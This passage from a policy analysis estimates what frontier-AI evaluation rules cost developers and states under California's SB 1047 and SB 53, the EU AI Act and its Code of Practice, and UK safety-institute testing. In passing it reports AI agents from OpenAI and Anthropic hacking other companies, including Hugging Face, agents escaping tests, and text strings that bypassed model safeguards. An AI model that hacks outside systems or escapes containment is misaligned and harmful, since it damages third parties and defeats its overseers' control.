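| Share of a $100 million training run | 0.8% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Share of a $1 billion training run | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

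"Not onerous" fairly describes the low and middle totals, but not the high total for a model just above the threshold. However, a developer with a $100 million training budget would be unlikely to buy the most expensive version of everything. The bill measured training costs at cloud prices, so all of these percentages would roughly double if measured against amortized cost.

These are gross costs. If the developer would have done all the testing anyway, the middle total falls by a third, to about $2 million. That remainder is staff and audit costs, which the committee's argument about existing tests does not cover. On these assumptions, documenting and auditing the work costs about twice as much as the tests. The totals leave out the costs of cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down, delay and legal liability.

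### Uncertainty and liability

Opponents were more worried about legal risk than about the price of testing. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the committee that the bill created "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs", but did not estimate those costs.

The Chamber's most precise complaint concerned a "limited duty exemption" in the version of the bill then before the committee. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that a model would have no hazardous capabilities, but it had to make that determination before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber called this a "catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models altogether.

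The Chamber was right about the exemption but overstated the consequence, because a developer that could not claim it could still have trained its model by accepting the full set of duties. The committee responded by removing the exemption, which ended the contradiction but also eliminated the cheapest way to comply. Even a developer confident that its model was harmless would now have had to pay for an assessment.

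Part of the objection still applied to the committee's text. Before training a model, developers had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance about it, even though it did not yet exist. The final text instead required reasonable care, which was easier to meet because a developer can act carefully and still be surprised by the result.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked whether data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained counted toward the $100 million. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a short report by the economic consultancy Encina Advisors, quotes the firm's questions.

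The bill settled most of these questions. It counted only computation, at average cloud prices, which excluded data, salaries and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. The final text also gave fine-tuning its own threshold of $10 million, separate from the cost of the base model. It was less clear whether earlier training runs counted, which could have determined whether the bill applied to some developers. With the factor of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and other development work, a model whose final run cost $60 million might have cost $72 million to $240 million in total computation.

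Encina also repeated the firm's warning that more startups would find their models covered as computing power grew. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so as computation got cheaper, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would eventually fall outside it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw this as a possible gap because the bill let regulators change the FLOP threshold but not the dollar amount. A startup that spent $20 million training its own model would not have been covered, however much computation it used.

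Encina made a better argument about the limits of testing. In 2023 researchers had found text strings that bypassed the safeguards of several leading models, so Encina reasoned that developers might be unable to affirm that a model posed no unreasonable risk. Getting a chatbot to write something objectionable is very different from causing mass casualties, and the final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Still, a developer that tested thoroughly would have kept detailed records of every weakness it found, and the Attorney General could have used those records against it after an accident. A $1 million test could therefore have exposed a company to a much larger claim.

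Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will cause $500 million of damage that it would have to pay for. Its expected liability is $500,000 a year, which is half the middle price of testing one model. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected liability is $5 million a year, which exceeds the middle total in the table above.

However, someone would suffer that damage with or without the law. Making the developer pay moves the loss from the victims to the company, so most of this liability adds to the company's costs but not to society's. Developers might also owe some of it under existing law, which SB 1047 left in place. The additional costs to society would be lawyers, insurance, and any harmless models that companies held back out of caution. The opponents had a reasonable case that these could exceed the cost of testing, but they did not estimate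 any of them.

### The forecast that the industry would leave

Encina Advisors concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. The report, which the California Chamber of Commerce hosts, is dated August 12, 2024, three days before amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty.

Nearly all of the report's many figures describe the size of the AI industry. Forbes's list of the 50 most promising private AI companies included 32 in California. AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the worldwide total. One industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic employed 111,259 people in the state, paid them $24.0 billion, and generated an estimated $1.86 billion in state income tax.

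That industry is much broader than AI. It is the official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. It had 3,496 establishments in California, while SB 1047 would have applied to the few companies able to spend $100 million on computation for a single model.

To estimate the lost tax revenue, Encina would have needed something like this:

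Tax lost per year = D × p × t

Here D is the number of developers the bill covers, p is the share of them that would leave because of it, and t is the average tax revenue each one generates. Encina estimated none of the three. Suppose covered developers accounted for a tenth of the $1.86 billion. The state would lose $18.6 million a year if a tenth of that activity left, and $186 million if all of it did. The loss depends almost entirely on p, and estimating p requires comparing the cost of compliance with the cost of moving.

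Encina acknowledged that the loss would be difficult to quantify because the industry was so young. It also made mistakes with some of its figures. It described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when the increase is about 132 percent. It cited one dataset in which the Bay Area had 59 percent of US job postings related to AI and another in which all of California had 15.31 percent, so the two can't measure the same thing. Correcting these mistakes would not change the forecast, because Encina did not derive it from the figures.

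It is also unclear what a company would have gained by moving to another US state, though Encina suggested that other states would be attractive destinations. The bill defined a developer as anyone who trains a covered model and did not mention where the company is based. A developer that moved to Texas would probably have faced the same duties for as long as it offered its model in California. To escape them, it would also have had to give up its Californian customers, which would have cost much more than moving alone.

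### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), he complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. The bill's standards applied whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

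Part of this argument is that a developer whose large model only answers customers' questions would waste money testing whether it could help build weapons. But the same general model can usually do both, and its developer may have little control over which one users ask for. A rule based on use would cost less only if regulators could tell in advance which models would be used only in harmless settings.

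On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 shaped SB 53. SB 53, Wiener's new bill, still focused on the largest developers but dropped most of what had made SB 1047 expensive. It did not ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it let developers write their own safety frameworks. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for a newly trained model.

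*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. One question the paper says California still has to settle is how detailed the published frameworks should be, and the answer will affect the cost of compliance.

SB 53 also inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Because the three laws require similar documents, a developer that complies in one state has done much of the work for the other two. It can use one framework and one incident team, organized around the shortest reporting deadline. The main exception is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028, which has no equivalent in California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed that requirement into law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing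 framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California followed on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must be ready by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, which check the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

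SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that audits are now mandatory for AI companies. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from January, describes an earlier version of the bill with a new state commission and verifiers that could certify AI models and withdraw their certificates. The software trade association BSA welcomed the August 24 amendments, which removed the commission and made the voluntary status explicit, but still opposed the bill as premature.

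SB 813 therefore imposes no direct compliance cost on developers. Some may buy an audit anyway, because the law makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. They would be paying for legal protection and could stop whenever it was no longer worth the fee.

### What the state expects to pay

California's official cost estimates cover public spending and leave out what developers would pay. Most of them also refer to earlier versions of the bills.

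| Measure | Version priced | Estimated cost to the state | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | July 2025 | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | Eight Department of Justice positions and outside consultants |
| SB 53 | July 2025 | $2.5 million in total | Planning a public computing cluster |
| AB 1405 | July 2025 | $5 million to $10 million a year | Enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them |
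| SB 813 | January 2026 | Unknown, potentially significant | Designating verifiers and hearing related court cases |
| Proposed ballot measure on AI | As proposed | Probably tens of millions a year | Registering companies, reviewing safety plans and proposed increases in capability, certifying evaluators |

The figures for SB 53 come from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The relevant one is the $2 million a year for enforcement, since the computing cluster is unrelated to testing. That amount would pay for two developers' tests at the middle price, which suggests that the state planned to review companies' reports rather than test their models itself.

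The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives a much higher cost for the register of auditors, perhaps partly because the register covers all kinds of AI systems, not just frontier models. The version of the bill it analyzed let the state recover its costs through enrollment fees. If fifty auditors enrolled and fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year and would presumably pass that on to clients. If only ten enrolled, each would owe $500,000 to $1 million a year, which would probably discourage small firms from enrolling.

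Public costs rise quickly when officials have to judge the models as well as the paperwork. The proposed California ballot measure would have the state evaluate companies' plans to expand what their AI can do and issue emergency orders. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, estimated that this would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of that, so developers would bear it on top of the cost of their own tests.

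*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how California commissioned economists to estimate the cost to companies of new privacy rules, including rules on automated decisions and risk assessments for cybersecurity. The analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 contain no comparable estimate for frontier developers.

### The missing audit fee

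There appears to be no published estimate of what a frontier AI audit will cost. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of AB 1405 warned of "costly, inconsistent, and potentially ineffective audits" without naming a fee. California's Board of Accountancy expected costs to differ between auditors. SB 813 lets verifiers charge "reasonable market rates" as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the market is too new to have a known rate.

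TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, a figure sometimes cited in this debate, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR needed an AI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and the work took six days instead of the planned two.

This figure is a poor guide to the price of an audit, though TNW uses it to put a number on the objection that verification is unaffordable. METR was reconstructing a single incident from an enormous set of records, whereas the procedural audit in Illinois should need very little computation. The figure also leaves out the investigators' time, and OpenAI, which supplied the credits free, probably spent less than the list price to provide them.

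Until someone publishes a fee for the Illinois audit, the range of $96,000 to $1.92 million assumed in the estimate for SB 1047 is a reasonable substitute, because both measures describe an audit of compliance. At that price, the audit would cost a company just above the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold between 0.02 and 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue.

Fees could start near the top of the range because every large developer will need an auditor from 2028, and opponents of AB 1405 argue that the field lacks qualified people. California's register could help companies find auditors, but it may not open until a year after the Illinois requirement begins. Fees should fall as more firms enter the market and learn to reuse their methods, unless auditors also have to test models.

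### Have AI companies left California?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is no sign of the departures that Encina predicted for SB 1047. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both 2026 auditor laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. A company planning to move to escape state regulation would have little reason to ask for similar requirements nationwide, although complying with one national law might also be cheaper than complying with many state laws.

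This is weak evidence against Encina's forecast, because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Encina expected companies to leave mainly because of uncertain liability, and SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no compulsory audit and much smaller fines. A company that accepts the cost of publishing a framework might still have moved to avoid the risk of a fine of 30 percent of its training costs. Eleven months is also a short time to relocate a research laboratory.

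Continued growth would not settle the question either. The AI industry has expanded so fast since 2024 that California could have lost part of its share while every company in the state grew. New laboratories might have opened elsewhere without any existing one closing. The Legislative Analyst's Office still says that the stricter rules in the proposed ballot measure could change how companies operate in California.

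Encina's figures could help answer the question, though they can't support its forecast. In 2023, before any of these laws took effect, California had 15.31 percent of US job postings in AI, compared with 7.89 percent in Texas and 5.29 percent in New York. If regulation were driving companies away, California's share should fall relative to that of Texas, which has no comparable law for frontier developers. New York will be a less useful comparison from 2027, when its own law takes effect. Even a clear shift toward Texas could have other causes, such as cheaper electricity and housing, so researchers would need to check whether companies the law covers moved more often than AI companies too small to be covered.

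## How large is the cost of the EU's evaluation duties?

In Europe, unlike in California, supporters of a testing duty published a cost estimate. In December 2023, when EU negotiators were about to settle the text of the AI Act, The Future Society released a memo estimating that the strictest rules then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The memo recommended tougher rules than the negotiators were considering. Opponents of the Act cited much higher figures, especially €400,000 per product and 17 percent of development costs, but those two figures concern a different part of the law.

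### How The Future Society reached its estimate

For internal tests on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months. Three of them would be operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in a job advertisement from Anthropic. Together they would cost about €362,500 for the three months. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training computation, so the same team would need 5.33 months for a model at 10^26 FLOP.

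The memo does not print its formula for external tests, but this one reproduces its results to the euro:

External cost = (1 + q) × (€30,000 + €61,965 × months)

Here q is the chance that the model fails and needs a second test. The €30,000 is a flat fee for the evaluating body. The monthly sum pays for ten expert-days at $3,000 each, plus the developer's staff who support the experts. At 10^24 FLOP, a test takes one month and q is 10 percent, for a cost of €101,162. At 10^26 FLOP, it takes three months and q is 90 percent, for a cost of €410,201.

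Technical documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000 at every size.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Internal tests | External tests | Paperwork | Total | Investment per model | Share | Rise needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | €61 million | 1.34% | Already above |
| 10^25 | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,281 | €234 million | 0.42% | 2.4-fold |
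| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1,028,439 | €457 million | 0.22% | 4.4-fold |
| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | €1,993 million | 0.07% | 14-fold |

(The shares match the memo's only if the compliance cost is itself counted as part of the investment. Otherwise the first would be 1.36 percent.)

At 10^26 FLOP, the cost could be ten times the estimate and still be below 1 percent of investment. This margin is the memo's best argument, because most of its inputs are guesses. Ten expert-days a month is about half of one person's working time, which is very little for examining one of the world's most powerful models. The Future Society based the flat fee on the cost of approving products such as electrical equipment, cars and medical devices, for which established tests exist. It expected external evaluation of AI to become similarly routine.

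The memo also assumes, generously, that although nine out of ten models at 10^26 FLOP fail their first external test, all of them pass the second. The Future Society reasoned that only an unusually careless developer would fail twice. If the chance of failure stayed at 90 percent each time, a developer would need ten tests on average instead of 1.9. External tests would then cost €2.2 million and the total would be €3.2 million, or 0.16 percent of investment. Developers would presumably fix some problems between tests, so they should need fewer than ten, but the memo leaves out the cost of those fixes.

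The memo's price for internal testing also covers only salaries, not computation. Computation accounts for about $174,000 of the middle price for a full test suite and $2.2 million of the high price. At the memo's exchange rate of about €0.92 to the dollar, adding even the higher amount would raise the total at 10^26 FLOP to only €3.4 million, or 0.17 percent.

The total also leaves out delay, which could matter more. At 10^26 FLOP, a delay would bring the total to 1 percent of investment if it cost the developer about €18.5 million in lost profit. If the model would have earned €1 million a day in profit, a delay of less than three weeks would be enough.

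### How the result depends on the investment figure

Hardware purchases make up 97 percent of the investment at 10^26 FLOP, but a ninety-day training run uses up only 8 percent of the hardware's value. If only that portion is counted, along with the memo's figures for labor and energy, the cost of the model falls from €1.99 billion to about €205 million. Compliance then amounts to 0.69 percent of the model's cost instead of 0.07 percent, and an increase of less than 50 percent in the compliance cost would bring it to 1 percent.

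The labor figure is the weakest part of the estimate for small models. The Future Society assumed labor costs of about €41 million, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, for models of every size. That sum makes up 68 percent of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model. If labor cost a tenth as much, the total investment would be only €23 million, and the same €823,662 would be 3.5 percent of it.

The percentages are therefore less robust than the euro amounts. A developer that can buy €2 billion of hardware can easily afford €1.4 million of compliance. Whether that cost is also a small share of its spending on each new model depends on how many models share the hardware.

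### What the final Act requires

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a draft provision that the European Parliament supported in June 2023 but that never became law. It would have covered "foundation models" of any size. Developers would have had to involve independent experts, test extensively throughout development, set up a quality management system, and address risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Future Society chose this text because it was the most demanding available and would therefore give an upper bound on the cost.

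The final Act requires evaluation only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires their developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The same duties apply when the model is open-source, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

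The most expensive row of the memo's table therefore covers models that usually have no evaluation duty. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can still designate it as posing such a risk. For models above the threshold, the memo's range is 0.07 to 0.42 percent. This range could change, because the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it would remove the presumption for the developers with the highest relative testing costs.

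### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't name any tests. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyze each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

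Kodama and Chen list four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

The Code sets a high standard for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and these must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If attackers could fine-tune a model or give it better tools, testers may have to do the same. They may also need to let it use more computation on each task. The memo's 2023 estimate could not have included the cost of meeting this standard, which rises as elicitation methods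 improve.

Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from the duty to hire external evaluators. One covers models that are similarly safe to an earlier model, which a company might show with comparable benchmark scores and a similar architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has that information, so the exemption mainly helps companies that release smaller or slightly changed versions of their own models. It is unlikely to help with a new flagship that is more capable than any earlier model.

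The other exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, some companies may legitimately spend nothing on external tests. Their costs would rise once enough evaluators were available.

Some duties continue after the full assessment. The company must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training computation. These can be automated and need not meet the Code's full testing standards. The company must also keep monitoring the model after release, and further rules apply when it changes the model or updates its risk report. It must review its safety framework at least every twelve months and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

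According to Kodama and Chen, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and keep its records for at least five years. A company can't meet a two-day deadline without staff and monitoring already in place, so it pays for this duty even if no incident ever happens.

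### A revised estimate

Some changes since 2023 make compliance cheaper. Article 55 does not require a quality management system, which made up most of the memo's €360,000 for paperwork. The Code lets companies share test methods and infrastructure and allows simplified compliance for smaller firms. But the Code's requirements for elicitation, external evaluation, monitoring and reporting go well beyond what The Future Society priced.

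The table below revises the estimate for a model at 10^26 FLOP. The internal team doubles from five to ten people. For each of the four risks named in the Code, three outside experts work for twenty business days, the minimum access period the Code recommends. That makes 240 expert-days instead of thirty, still at $3,000 a day. The developer's support staff, the evaluator's fee and the 90 percent chance of a second test stay the same, but the second test now represents the Code's repeat assessment.

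The costs of computation, a secure test environment, and a one-third share of a laboratory trial come from the middle price for a full test suite, although the Code does not specifically require such a trial. Staff costs cover three employees working on the framework and reports for a year and two on monitoring and incidents, at €200,000 per employee.

| Item | The Future Society | Revised for the adopted rules |
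|---|---|---|
| Internal testing staff | €644,000 | €1,288,000 |
| Computation and secure environment | None | €206,000 |
| External evaluation | €410,000 | €1,511,000 |
| Share of a laboratory trial | None | €582,000 |
| Documentation, framework and reports | €360,000 | €600,000 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | None | €400,000 |
| **Total** | **€1,414,000** | **€4,587,000** |
| Share of €1.99 billion investment | 0.07% | 0.23% |
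| Share of €205 million, with hardware depreciated | 0.69% | 2.2% |

The revised total is about three times the original. It leaves out the costs of delay, security against theft, and repairs to a model that fails. The staff numbers are assumptions, and a developer that assessed the risks with fewer people would pay much less. The estimate also treats all of the work as new. If a company would have done half of it anyway, the law would add only about €2.3 million to its costs, and some of the paperwork could also be used to comply with California or New York law.

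The Future Society was therefore right that evaluation costs little compared with buying the hardware for a model at 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate was not the upper bound it claimed, because the Code requires more than it assumed Article 28b would. Companies just above the threshold have more reason to complain, since the revised bill would be 2 percent of the memo's figure for investment in a 10^25 FLOP model, though the developer of such a model might reasonably test less.

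### Where the 17 percent comes from

The 17 percent figure is older than any EU rule on general-purpose models. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), who wrote the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission. They estimated what it would cost for a hypothetical average AI product, developed for €170,000, to meet five requirements proposed for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets into a school.

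| Requirement | Yearly cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The study's compliance cost of €29,277 is 17.2 percent of €170,000. About €11,000 of the cost is 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, and most of the rest is a fifth of an employee's time and €5,000 of security testing. None of these amounts was calculated as a share of development costs, so the study provides no basis for applying the percentage to the memo's €1.99 billion model. Doing so would give a compliance cost of €343 million, enough to employ more than 1,700 people for a year at €200,000 each.

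People began quoting the percentage without its context almost immediately. In April 2021 the legal information service DataGuidance reported in a headline that compliance would cost "17% of total AI investment costs". In July Mueller announced a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The report's €31 billion estimate equals 17.2 percent of €182 billion, which was the total EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 in a forecast used by Renda and colleagues.

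That calculation treats every AI product as high-risk and assumes that no company already meets any of the requirements. Renda and colleagues expected only 10 percent of products to be covered, and they subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway. Using the same investment forecast, they estimated a total of €4.4 billion over the same five years, including certification.

The think tank CEPS, which had led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated the cost. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary, since sectors making up as much as 35 percent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. The Commission replied that the rules covered particular uses within those sectors, and the proposal supports this. Mueller made a better argument when he asked why the law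 was needed if companies already did most of the required work. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' good will.

### Where the €400,000 comes from

The larger figure originated in Renda and colleagues' interview with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. The interview concerned a firm with 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system. Setting up such a system and having the product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Maintenance would cost another €71,400 a year, bringing the first-year total to €264,400 to €401,450.

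Mueller applied "up to €400,000" to a small business with €10 million in turnover and calculated that it would consume about 40 percent of the firm's profits. CEPS responded that its original numbers were different and that Mueller had probably added the set-up and maintenance costs together. This was a little unfair, because the CEPS study itself includes the total of €401,450. The better objection is that the study's estimates for a small firm are lower. For a company with 50 employees, it estimates €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or about €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has a quality management system.

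Both the people who thought the law ruinous and those who thought it negligible were relying on the same interview about a medical device, though neither side seems to have noticed. The Future Society took its €330,000 for a quality management system from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, and the amount closely matches Cobbaert's upper estimate of €330,050. It then added €30,000 for technical documentation, which that estimate already includes.

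The double counting makes the memo's total slightly too high. But the source uses a labor rate of €32 an hour, which experts at the study's workshop considered too low for AI staff. The memo's salary of €200,000 is about three times that rate. A frontier developer also has far more than 100 employees to train and coordinate, so €330,000 would probably be too little if it needed such a system at all.

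Both figures are still in use. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write that bringing "some AI systems and models" into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, citing the EU's medical device regulation and a study of practitioners' opinions. For the 17 percent figure, they cite the CEPS article that explains why it does not fully apply even to most high-risk systems. Their paper is about how companies might exploit gaps in the Act to save money, and companies would have that incentive even if compliance cost less. But neither figure shows how strong that incentive is for a developer of general-purpose models.

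The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm with a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year afterward. The lower figure appears to be the study's €319,000, which already includes the first year's maintenance. Actual costs may not be known for some time. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now take effect in stages in late 2027 and 2028.

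### What developers said about the Code

Meta and Google both criticized the Code of Practice without saying how much testing would cost them. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, citing concerns about copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

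xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list of signatories as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which contain no testing duties. That suggests that evaluation was not the part of the Code that xAI found hardest to accept. It is weak evidence about cost, however, because Article 55 would have required xAI to evaluate its models whether it signed or not.

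Refusing to sign may not save money either. Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote suggest a gap analysis for companies that don't sign, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. Signing gives a company a clearer idea of what the regulator will ask for, but it doesn't guarantee safety from enforcement, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

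The trade association ACT commissioned one of the few recent surveys with figures in euros. According to Mills, the survey estimated in February 2026 that European and British technology startups lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year because regulation delays their AI launches. For small firms directly covered by the rules, the range is €160,000 to €453,000. These losses come from delay, not from testing, and very few startups train models above 10^25 FLOP. Neither the Commission nor academic researchers appear to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 of what the evaluation duties in Article 55 cost.

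Trade secrets are a more specific concern, since a leaked model could cost its developer far more than any evaluation. In August 2026 Google DeepMind began a trial in which encryption kept the evaluators from seeing the model and the company from seeing the test questions. The company and its partners, including Singapore's safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. Mills notes that the method may not work as well for more complex models. If it does work for them, companies could spend less on secure rooms and supervised access, but they would have to pay for specialized computing.

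### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first cases arose from incidents at AI laboratories, not from a missing evaluation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into these incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the two developers' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations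 that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some argue that this exempts laboratory tests. But signatories to the Code are expected to assess and reduce risks during development as well as after release.

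The outcome could considerably change the cost of evaluation. If the Commission can penalize a developer when an agent escapes from a test, secure test environments become part of the compliance cost. The revised estimate includes only €46,000 for such an environment, on the assumption that the developer already has most of what it needs. If the exemption applies, developers will still want to contain their agents, but the Act won't determine how much they spend on it.

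Large fines may lead developers to spend more than the rules require. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, about 65 times the revised estimate. Spending another €4.6 million on tests would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the maximum fine by just over 1.5 percentage points. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so developers have little evidence of how likely a fine is or how much testing would prevent one.

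## Who pays when governments and independent evaluators do the testing?

The revised estimate for Europe includes €1.5 million for external evaluation and assumes the developer pays all of it. But taxpayers fund government testers, and some nonprofit evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine, so a developer can report a very low compliance cost even when the tests are expensive.

### Testing by agreement

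AISI and CAISI, the British and American safety institutes, test frontier models under voluntary agreements. A developer gives the institute access to a model before release, along with enough computing capacity to run it many times and staff to answer questions. The institute runs its own tests and shares its findings, and the developer decides whether to change the model. AISI also tests models after release.

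The UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) reported in July that AISI had access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI also seeks outside help with its tests through tenders such as DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, so some of the public money goes to private testers.

The length of a test depends partly on how early the developer grants access. The US executive order on frontier models allows the government up to 30 days, close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for external evaluators. Running the model may take only a small part of that time. Two OpenAI tools recently broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Testers need the remaining time to prepare the environment, repeat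 the test and work out what the results mean.

AISI can't demand any of this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release but note that it relies on developers' goodwill. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the same problem in November, adding in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. A company could therefore still release a model after a taxpayer-funded test found a serious danger.

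### What a government test costs

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put the figure at £80 million in a speech on December 5, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The budget may have grown, or the two figures may count different things.

DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 models but does not say over what period. The table below divides both budgets by 30 models, first assuming AISI tested them all in one year, then assuming it tested them over the 29 months from its founding in November 2023 to March 2026. The second column assumes the same budget throughout.

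| Yearly budget | 30 models in one year | 30 models in 29 months |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | £2.2 million per model | £5.3 million per model |
| £80 million | £2.7 million per model | £6.4 million per model |

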